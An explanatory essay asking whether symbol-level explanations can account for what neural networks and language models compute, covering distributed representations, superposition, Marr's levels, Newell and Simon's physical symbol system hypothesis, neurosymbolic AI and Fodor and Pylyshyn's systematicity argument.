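# Can symbol-level explanations account for what neural networks compute?

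## Symbols, rules and distributed representations

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of weighted sums. Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. People explain reasoning with concepts and rules rather than numbers. For example, someone concludes that a shop is shut because it is Sunday and the shop shuts on Sundays. Cognitive scientists have long asked whether explanations of this kind can account for what a neural network does, and the success of language models has given them new examples to study.

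A symbol is a discrete token that stands for something and that a process can copy, compare and combine with other tokens. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, separates two parts of this definition, that symbols refer to things and that rules operate on them. A number inside a network could well refer to something without any process handling it as a token. A symbol-level explanation explains a system's behaviour in terms of symbols and the rules that operate on them.

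### One task, two machines

A lamp with two switches should light when exactly one switch is on, a function logicians call exclusive-or. One machine can do this by following three rules: if both switches are off, the lamp stays off; if both are on, it stays off; otherwise, it lights. We can then explain why the lamp is dark by pointing to the rule that applied.

The other machine is a network. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, describes one small enough to check by hand. Each of its two input units holds 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. A hidden unit adds the inputs and turns on if the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both switches are on. The output unit also adds the inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and lights the lamp if the result exceeds 0.5. A natural reading is that the hidden unit stands for "both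 switches are on".

Rumelhart and colleagues chose those numbers by hand. When they used a training procedure to find the numbers instead, one network reached roughly the reverse arrangement after 558 passes through the four cases. Its hidden unit turns on when neither switch is on, and then keeps the output unit off.

| Switches | Lamp | Hidden unit, hand-set network | Sum at output, hand-set network | Hidden unit, trained network |
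|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off | off | 0 | on |
| off, on | on | off | 1 | off |
| on, off | on | off | 1 | off |
| on, on | off | on | 2 − 2 = 0 | off |

All three machines agree on every input, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the lamp. A person who explained the trained network by a unit that detects "both" would predict every output correctly but misdescribe the mechanism. Even "on" and "off" are approximations for this network, because its units follow a smooth curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore typically used 0.1 and 0.9 as training targets.

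### From units to language models

Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network holds a number called its activation. Each connection between units has a number called its weight, and the influence of one unit on the next is the activation multiplied by the weight. Each unit adds up the influences on it and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. ReLU, a common choice today, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. A layer's activations, written as a list, are its activation vector. All the vectors the layer could hold make up its activation space, which is a plane for two units and a *d*-dimensional space for *d* units. Training compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Smolensky observes that the weights come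 to play the role that a program plays in an ordinary computer. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should represent.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or other marks, and is trained to predict the next token from those before it. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that keeps an activation vector at each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. An operation called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, and the contents of the vectors determine which ones. In "Mary thanked John because he", the vector at "he" can pick up information from the vector at "John". In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare this to memory addressing in a conventional computer, a central operation of symbolic machines. Tokens are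 discrete, so a language model's inputs and outputs are symbols, and the dispute is about the vectors in between.

### Local and distributed representation

The hidden unit in the hand-set network represents one thing, which no other unit represents. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Rumelhart and colleagues produced a small distributed representation by training a network to pass eight items, each with its own input unit, through three hidden units. Three on-off units have eight possible patterns, enough to give each item its own binary number. Training often produced such a code, but in one run some hidden units had values of 0.5.

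Distributed codes generalise without a separate mechanism for doing so. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, further changes confine the fact to the part of the pattern unique to chimpanzees. An observer could describe this behaviour with the rule "what holds of one ape probably holds of the others", but no component of the network contains that rule. Hinton and colleagues still saw distributed patterns as one way to implement symbolic schemes, but warned that such schemes may capture only the "coarse features" of the underlying processing.

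Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to distinguish two arrangements that are both called "distributed", compositional codes and dense codes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a red square turns on two of them. A dense code represents the sixteen combinations with four units, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers. The compositional code suits a symbolic account well, since "red" and "square" have separate units that can be combined freely. In the dense code, generally no weighted sum of the units picks out red.

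Researchers often try to find out what a layer represents by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations that detects some property. A probe for red would succeed perfectly on the sixteen-unit local code by adding up the units for red squares, red circles and so on, even though the code has no separate unit for red. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept the probe detects.

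### Features as directions

People who study trained networks mostly speak of features, but the term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it includes such things as a mixture of cat and car. The second, "any property that humans understand", is too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may use a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They provisionally adopt the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers also use "feature" both for a property of the input and for whatever inside the network carries it. Philosophers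 call the property the content and the carrier the vehicle. Using "feature" only for the property is clearest.

On the linear representation hypothesis, the vehicles are directions in activation space. A layer's activation vector *h* is then a sum,

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … ,

where each *w* is a fixed direction belonging to one feature and each *x* is the strength with which that feature is present. The famous early case came from vectors for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction encoded gender. There is a reason to expect such an arrangement. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum can select a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

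Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is so loose that they doubt it should be called a hypothesis. Their survey also gives an example of why the choice of concepts matters. Researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello, then fitted linear probes for the colour of the stone on each square. These probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. A symbolic account limited to black and white would have missed the information that the second set of probes found.

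### More features than units

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so one might expect a layer of *d* units to hold at most *d* features. Networks can hold more by letting the directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with two units and three features:

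- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue is (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Multiplying the activation vector by a feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives the reading for that feature. When only red is present, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves red. When red and green are both fully present, the vector is (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which gives the right two features at half strength. When all three are fully present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same point as no colour. Likewise, a dark red at a third of full strength falls on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. If at most two of the three colours ever occur together,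 each point represents only one colour.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues observed this by training a network with two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far results from such toy networks apply to real ones. In principle, though, real networks have room for many features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Recovering the features is harder. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map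 that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active features.

This complicates symbol-level explanation. Neither unit in the colour example stands for a colour. The first, for instance, goes up with red and down with both green and blue. The units look muddled when inspected one by one, although the code is orderly once the directions are known. Even a direction falls short of a symbol. It comes in degrees, it picks up interference from neighbouring directions, and its existence shows only that something in the network stands for, say, Paris. Rules also need a process that can copy the item, compare it with others or put it in a role such as "the city she left".

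### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine takes three kinds of description. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. A cash register, in his example, adds because the bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in separate piles, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the numbers are represented and the procedure for adding them, for instance Arabic numerals added from the right with carrying. The level of physical realisation describes the device that carries out the procedure, such as transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr called this last level "implementation", but most of the literature on networks uses that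 word for the relation between a machine and the algorithm it carries out. The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and the same algorithm can run on very different hardware, including a tic-tac-toe machine built out of Tinkertoys.

In the lamp example, the problem is exclusive-or, and the rule list, the hand-set network and the trained network solve it by different steps. Most of the argument about symbols in networks is about such steps, at the algorithmic level. Symbols are much less contentious at the computational level. Griffiths and colleagues hold that grammar, logic and other symbolic systems correctly describe the problems that people and language models solve, even if they solve them through non-symbolic processes that closely approximate those systems.

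A symbol-level explanation can describe a network's task correctly but its procedure incorrectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on counting the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. "It counts the letters" is a fair description of the task, but it must be wrong as a description of the procedure, since counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30.

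### Three questions

Writers on this subject often conflate three questions. The first is whether intelligence requires symbols, a question about every possible mind, to which Newell and Simon answered yes. The second is whether a given network implements a symbol system, which depends on the steps that network actually carries out. The third is whether a symbolic description explains what the network does. This last question is about the description itself, and it is the one at issue when people ask whether symbols can account for what networks compute.

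The other two questions bear on this one less directly than they might seem to. If intelligence requires symbols, then an intelligent network must contain a symbolic algorithm, and it makes sense to look for it. Finding that algorithm would explain at least the behaviour it covers, but failing to find one would not show that rules can't explain the network. As Marr pointed out, the temperature and pressure of a gas explain a good deal about it without an equation for each particle. Rules might explain a network in the same way, even if nothing inside it corresponds to each individual rule. A person can consistently deny that intelligence needs symbols or that a particular network has any, and still think a set of rules is the best available explanation of most of what the network does. How good the approximation has to be, and whether it has to match the network's inner steps or only its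 outputs, is a separate question.

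## Newell and Simon's hypothesis that intelligence requires symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs and used them as models of human thought. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, they argued that nothing can be generally intelligent without symbols. Because this claim depends on what a symbol is, they begin the published lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), by defining the term.

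### What counts as a symbol system

A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are symbols in a physical arrangement, such as side by side. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates a process, the system interprets the expression by carrying out that process.

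Suppose a calendar program stores the line "remind Ann Friday". The three words are symbols and the line is an expression. "Ann" designates an entry in the address book, because the program can use the word to find the entry and then use its contents. "Remind" designates the process of sending a message, and the program interprets the word by sending one. Designation in this sense is only a kind of access, so the program need not understand who Ann is.

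Newell and Simon add five requirements of "completeness and closure":

1. Free designation: a symbol can designate any expression at all, so "Ann" could just as well name a shopping list. What a longer expression designates depends on its symbols and their arrangement.
2. Designated processes: for every process the machine can perform, some expression designates it.
3. Free editing: the machine can create any expression and change it in any way.
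4. Stability: an expression stays as it is until some process changes or deletes it.
5. Unbounded storage: there is essentially no limit to the number of expressions the machine can hold.

The calendar program fails most of these, but a general-purpose computer comes close to meeting them all, especially one programmed in LISP, a language built for handling lists of symbols. Newell and Simon intended the resemblance because they wanted to describe a class of machine that computer scientists already knew. Newell (1980), in *Physical symbol systems*, later pointed out that "symbol" here is a term defined by the theory. The claim that it also covers the symbols people use every day is a further hypothesis.

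### Necessary and sufficient

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon use "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of the same scope as a human being's, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

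"Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. Searle's objections to explanation by symbols mostly concern this half of the hypothesis. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system". This half matters more for neural networks because, if it is true, every generally intelligent network has a symbol-level explanation that describes its actual steps as well as its task.

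A network that only controls a lamp could lack symbols without counting against the hypothesis, which is about intelligent systems. There is also no time limit on the analysis, so if researchers fail to find symbols in an intelligent network, a defender can always reply that they have not finished looking. The five requirements reduce this problem by giving a critic something definite to test.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is a claim about how an intelligent system itself is built. It differs from the well-known fact that a universal computer can carry out any precisely specified computation. That fact implies that a universal computer can simulate a brain if everything the brain does is computable. But it could do so even if the brain had no symbols, just as a computer can simulate a storm. In Newell and Simon's history, the early theory of computation treated data as meaningless marks.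 The idea that a symbol can designate another structure arrived only in 1956 with list processing, in which lists held the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating further structures.

We can't infer whether a language model has symbols for Paris or Sunday from the fact that it runs on a digital computer, even though digital computers are about as close to symbol systems as any real machine. The computer's symbols stand for weights and activations, and its rules are those of arithmetic. Derthick and Plaut (1986), in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, use Newell's term "Turing tarpit" for this kind of confusion, which treats all universal machines as equivalent and ignores differences in their structure. They add that the claim that symbol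 systems are sufficient for intelligence would be empty if a symbol system could qualify by simulating a non-symbolic one.

### The evidence in 1976

Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove the hypothesis by logic alone, so they treated it as an empirical generalisation that could turn out to be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which has many exceptions but helps researchers know what kind of cause to look for. The comparison is a little too favourable, because a single intelligent system without symbols would refute the hypothesis, which covers all intelligent systems, whereas the germ theory is about most diseases and allows exceptions such as scurvy.

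Newell and Simon argued that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence by pointing to two decades of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work, interpreted visual scenes and played games. Chess programs, for example, had progressed from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence that symbol systems are necessary came from psychology. Researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote programs that modelled the steps. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to separate general methods from knowledge of a particular task, came from these transcripts. The transcripts were evidence about how people solve problems, but they covered only one species, and people thinking aloud can report only what they can put into words, which favours symbolic steps.

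Their remaining argument was that nobody had a competing account. The main alternatives they considered, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were too vague to show that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. Language models have removed this argument. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with SOAR, a model of cognition from the 1980s that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. Language models store vectors, yet even the early model GPT-3 could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human reasoning. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such successes weaken the case for symbolic processes in human minds, because networks now have abilities that once seemed to require symbols. The hypothesis could still be true if the networks turn out to be symbol systems inside.

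### Networks that follow rules without containing them

Derthick and Plaut tested several networks of the 1980s against the definition. One, by Touretzky and Hinton, carries out if-then rules. It has a separate set of units for each rule, wired to the units that represent the facts the rule matches, adds or deletes. Because an explanation that cites the rules corresponds to the network's physical structure, Derthick and Plaut count the network as a symbol system implemented in units.

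Derthick and Plaut reached a different conclusion about Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, which takes in the sound of an English verb and produces the sound of its past tense. After training, it also handles verbs that were not in its training data. It behaves as if it followed the rule "add -ed", with exceptions such as "sang", but its knowledge consists of many small influences between fragments of sound. No expression in the network designates the rule, so the network fails the requirement of designated processes. Derthick and Plaut allow that it would fit the weaker hypothesis that rules can explain intelligence whether or not the intelligent system contains them.

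In their view, even the weaker hypothesis fails for the same network while it is still learning. Children learning the past tense go through a stage of overapplying the regular rule, as in "goed". The stages blend into one another, and a child may use several past forms of one verb in the same conversation. Competition between the network's small influences explains this well. A large set of fine-grained, interacting rules might reproduce the behaviour too, but the more rules there are, the harder it becomes to say what any one of them is doing, so the set could match the behaviour without making it intelligible.

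Derthick and Plaut also thought that non-symbolic networks could not be universal. Such a network keeps all its knowledge in a finite structure, while a symbol system has a finite control part that works on an unlimited store of data. They argued that learning does not remove this limit, because it changes the machine instead of running it. Touretzky and Hinton's network avoids the limit because it keeps its facts in the changing states of its memory units, apart from the weights that act on them. Derthick and Plaut concluded that a full theory of intelligence would need a hybrid, in which a symbol system directs networks that carry out practised skills. Two years later, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks can only implement symbol systems, which left no such role for networks.

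### Five requirements for a language model

A language model has the separation that Derthick and Plaut looked for, because its weights stay fixed while it runs and the text it reads and writes keeps growing. How well it meets the five requirements depends on whether it is allowed to write out intermediate steps and run code before answering, and on whether "symbol" refers to the tokens of the text or to patterns in the activation vectors.

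| Requirement | Answering at once | With written steps and code tools |
|---|---|---|
| Free designation | Tokens largely meet it; open for vectors | Met by tokens and by names in programs |
| Designated processes | Tokens meet it in part; vectors fail | Met for programs and for tasks the model can name; failed for the operations of the weights |
| Free editing | Failed | Met |
| Stability | Tokens meet it; unclear for vectors | Met by files, and by text that the model can still read |
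| Unbounded storage | Failed | Met if outside storage counts |

A prompt can stipulate that "zib" stands for a certain list of names, and a model that must answer immediately can then answer questions about zib. Attention gives the model access to the list, much as a memory address would, and Newell and Simon saw the memory address as a clear physical example of a designating symbol. The freedom to assign meanings to words is imperfect, because the statistics of the training text can interfere with systematic reasoning, as Griffiths and colleagues note. For example, a prompt that redefines "cat" as a kind of boat conflicts with what the model has learned about cats.

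Tokens also designate some processes. For example, the model can translate when given the word "translate", which is interpretation in Newell and Simon's sense. But no known expressions designate the individual operations that the weights carry out, so at that level the model resembles the past-tense network.

The model cannot edit freely, because it has a fixed number of layers, cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, and can write only its answer. Its storage is limited by the number of units and by the context window, the longest stretch of text it can take in at once. Every real computer is finite too, which is presumably why Newell and Simon wrote "essentially" unbounded, but an owner can add storage to a computer without redesigning its processor. Stability is harder to judge. The prompt doesn't change, but every layer revises the vectors, and there is no agreed test for whether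 a pattern has survived a revision or been replaced by another.

Most of this changes when a model writes out its steps. Each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next, so it can build long expressions. It cannot erase anything, but it can write out a corrected copy. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used a simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks up a rule for the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols at the end and deletes the first. They proved that 2,027 such rules are enough to imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They then wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

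The proof relies on an unusual way of running the model, in which new symbols are added to the end of a string of any length while the context window moves along behind, so the unlimited memory is in the string, outside the network. Because the result is about universality, it also faces the problem of the Turing tarpit. A model that could imitate any machine need not be using symbols when it answers an ordinary question.

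Code tools provide the same powers more conveniently. The model writes a program, a conventional interpreter runs it, and files keep the results until something changes them. A program is an expression that designates a process, so any process that can be programmed now has an expression. The model can also write itself an instruction such as "find the awkward sentence" and carry it out, which is enough for designation. But the series of operations by which the weights find that sentence still has no expression.

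The model, its text and its tools together therefore come close to being a physical symbol system. A symbol-level explanation of the whole could list what the model wrote and what the interpreter did with it, but it would leave out how the model chose each token, where much of the intelligence seems to lie. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in the representations of a wide range of networks, but rejects the conclusion that successful networks must implement symbol systems, because the match is only approximate. If that is right, and if some of those networks are generally intelligent, then Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system is false as they stated it, although an explanation in symbols could still be nearly correct.

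### Counting more things as symbols

A defender can also save the claim that intelligence requires symbols by loosening the definition of a symbol. In 1993 Vera and Simon answered researchers who held that everyday intelligence depends on direct interaction with a situation and very little on symbols. They argued that systems built on that principle, including ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle, are symbolic too. Touretzky and Pomerleau, the latter of whom had built ALVINN, objected in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* (1994) that this "burst the seams" of the hypothesis. The objection is a good one, because if any internal signal that guides behaviour is a symbol, then every working control system has symbols, and finding them in an intelligent system is unsurprising.

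Nilsson (2007), in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, reviewed four kinds of attack on the hypothesis, and Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, summarises his replies. Some critics said that symbols need a connection to the world, and Nilsson answered that the hypothesis already includes one. Others said that brains are not computers, and he answered that brains do compute. Others thought that much apparently intelligent behaviour was mindless, and he answered that mindless constructs yield only mindless behaviour. The fourth attack, that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, matters most for neural networks. Nilsson partly accepted it and suggested that physical symbol systems should include numbers as well as symbols.

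Rosenbloom thinks this concession is needed because the original evidence has weakened. Newell and Simon based their claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence partly on the success of symbolic programs, but numerical methods now do better on many of the same problems. A symbol system can still carry out numerical methods, since it is universal. Neural networks also cast doubt on the claim that symbol systems are necessary, because they offer a working alternative.

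Rosenbloom's solution is to reduce a symbol to an atom, which is indivisible and distinct from other atoms. Designation, interpretation and the ability to combine become optional, and a symbol may have a number attached. A unit in a network is then a symbol whose number is its activation. A connection is an expression made of two units, with its weight as the number, and it designates the process of multiplying by that weight. Rosenbloom works through a small network that maps one word to another and finds that its internal units designate processes but no objects. He revises the hypothesis to say that "hybrid symbol systems" are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, so the success of networks becomes evidence for it.

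Rosenbloom's definition makes networks symbol systems by giving up what made the original claim interesting. Under it, the hidden unit in the lamp network was a symbol before anyone knew whether it detected "both on" or "both off". An explanation in terms of such symbols always exists, but it only restates the weighted sums. Rosenbloom leaves open whether networks have or need symbols in the traditional sense, and thinks this cannot be resolved without more evidence.

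*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) keeps a more familiar notion of symbols but gives them a smaller role. It proposes that symbols are mainly tools for communicating with others, and that an agent also uses them on itself to formulate and justify patterns of neural activity. On this view, thinking happens in the neural activity, which the symbols characterise. This is consistent with a model reasoning better when it writes down its steps, because the written steps could help a great deal without being the thinking itself.

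### Networks with a symbol system attached

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure neural networks, argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbol manipulation. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) presents OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 as evidence that the industry had adopted his view without admitting it. Both models could write Python code and run it in an interpreter, which is clearly a symbol system. When xAI launched Grok 4, it published results showing that the model did much better with tools than without on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Marcus also cited a gain on a mathematics competition. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the research group Epoch AI objected that xAI should not have included a Python setting for two of the competitions in its charts,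 because contestants are meant to work by hand.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a cleaner comparison from a robotics experiment. Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz tested a network joined to a symbolic planner against two purely neural models that control robots. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack from one peg to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The hybrid solved the three-block version 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the better neural model. On a four-block version that none of them had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the neural models always failed. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built. The result is good evidence that explicit rules extend to larger cases of a puzzle whose rules someone already knows, but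 much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

Marcus's case from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is weaker still. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he notes that its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it a large if-then structure in the style of classical AI. But conventional software surrounds every commercial model. Showing that this file accounts for the agent's skill would require comparing the agent with and without it, which Marcus does not do.

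Other researchers reject combining neural networks with symbolic systems. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Neither objection applies strongly to code tools, because the model writes the program itself and the interpreter does not need to learn.

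Showing that symbolic tools are useful does not establish Newell and Simon's hypothesis that intelligence requires symbols. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and says this is why we invented computers. Newell and Simon's standard is the scope of human intelligence, so a model that fails where people commonly fail could still meet it. In a tool-using model, the network has to decide which program to write before an interpreter can run it, and the hypothesis holds for the network only if the network contains symbols of its own.

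## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks can only implement symbol systems

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that behaviour is enough to decide whether a network contains symbols of its own, without looking inside it. Their target was connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They observed that the thoughts a person can have come in related families, and argued that only structured symbols could explain this. If so, a network is a poor model of the mind unless it has such symbols, in which case it is just another way to build a symbol system. They were writing about minds, but the same reasoning applies to any network whose abilities come in such families.

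### Expressions with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that can infer A from "A and B". One is a small network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule: whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, write P. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains A as a part. In the network, only the node's label has parts, and the network would run the same way if someone erased the labels. The tape machine's rule also covers every conjunction, however long its two halves are, whereas the network needs another node and another connection for each new case.

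They call machines of the second kind Classical and define them by two conditions. First, complex representations have simpler representations as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Second, the machine's processes respond to this structure, as the tape rule responds to the word "and". A mind that meets both conditions has a "language of thought". Fodor and Pylyshyn intend the conditions literally. The parts must be physical structures in the brain or machine, and these structures must cause its behaviour.

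Fodor and Pylyshyn do not require a Classical machine to have its rules written down. Its whole program can be wired in, as long as the data it works on are structured expressions. Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system is stricter, because it requires an expression that designates each process. The past-tense network could therefore meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard without an expression for the rule "add -ed", but its representations of verbs would need to have parts that its processing responds to.

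### The two premises about thought

Their older premise is that thought is productive, meaning that a person could have an unlimited number of different thoughts. A finite brain can manage this only by building thoughts out of reusable parts. Nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limits of memory and attention. People can understand longer sentences, and add longer numbers, when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they aren't limited by what they know. Memory can likewise be added to a Turing machine without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself.

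Rumelhart and McClelland rejected this premise, pointing out that people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily understand the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts clauses inside clauses. Still, they chose not to base their argument on an idealisation that their opponents refused to accept.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main premise is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A traveller who memorises a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but someone who has learned the language can say both. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger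 than the triangle, it should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They accepted that this was an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer.

Inference is systematic too. It would be strange if someone could infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went", but not from "John, Mary and Susan went". The parts of a thought also have to keep their meanings from one thought to the next. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

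Structured representations explain all of this. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of parts for John, loving and the girl, then anyone who can assemble it can also assemble the thought that the girl loves John. If each thought is a single node, a network could have one node without the other. A connectionist could build only networks that have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this stipulates the fact to be explained. They argue that something in nature must make minds systematic, and that a Classical architecture was the only thing then known to do so.

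### If networks only implement

This left connectionists with a dilemma. A network could explain systematic thought only if its representations had parts and its processes responded to them, but such a network would be an implementation of a Classical machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn list four options. Connectionists could keep unstructured representations and accept that they cannot explain systematic thought. They could adopt structured representations but keep association as the only mental process, in which case the structure would have no effect. They could present networks as theories of how the brain implements symbols. Or they could give up the claim to explain cognition in general and keep networks for tasks that consist of statistical inference.

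Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can implement symbol systems, but a network in that role explains much less. A VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that switch when their input crosses a threshold, and nobody explains its programs that way. Units are in turn implemented in cells, and cells in molecules, so a theory of units would have no more claim to be psychology than biochemistry does. If a language model implements a symbol system, the expressions it builds and the rules it applies to them completely explain its reasoning. Describing its weights would add little, just as describing a computer's transistors adds little to an explanation of how a spreadsheet works.

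Fodor and Pylyshyn recognise a limit on how complete a symbol-level explanation can be. They hold that behaviour is always the joint effect of the symbols and the physical medium, so errors, delays and the effects of damage can depend on the medium. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, built their reply on this concession. They accept that networks are implementations but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. One can specify a program without mentioning the hardware, but explaining how a person performs can require details of the physical medium.

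One of their examples concerns speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that lasts under a second has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. One procedure for addition takes one from the second number and adds it to the first until the second reaches zero. This algorithm is correct, but it needs a million steps to add a million to a million, which most people can do in less than a second. Even if the real limit were a hundred times higher, facts about the implementation would rule this algorithm out as an account of how people add.

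Another example is inference that allows exceptions. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine infers that he is off to buy a newspaper, unless it is Christmas Day, or Fred is already reading *The Times*, or someone is mugging him. A rule that covered this would need an endless list of exceptions. Chater and Oaksford suggest that a network makes such default inferences easily because of the similarity between its patterns, just as learning about chimpanzees and onions changes its predictions about gorillas. If so, the implementation contributes to the reasoning itself as well as to its speed.

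The example of addition shows only that the network helps to determine which symbolic explanation is true. Fred's newspaper is a more serious problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because it may be impossible to state the symbolic explanation in finite form. GPT-4 poses a similar problem when it has trouble counting to 29 but not to 30, since the rules of counting are the same for both numbers.

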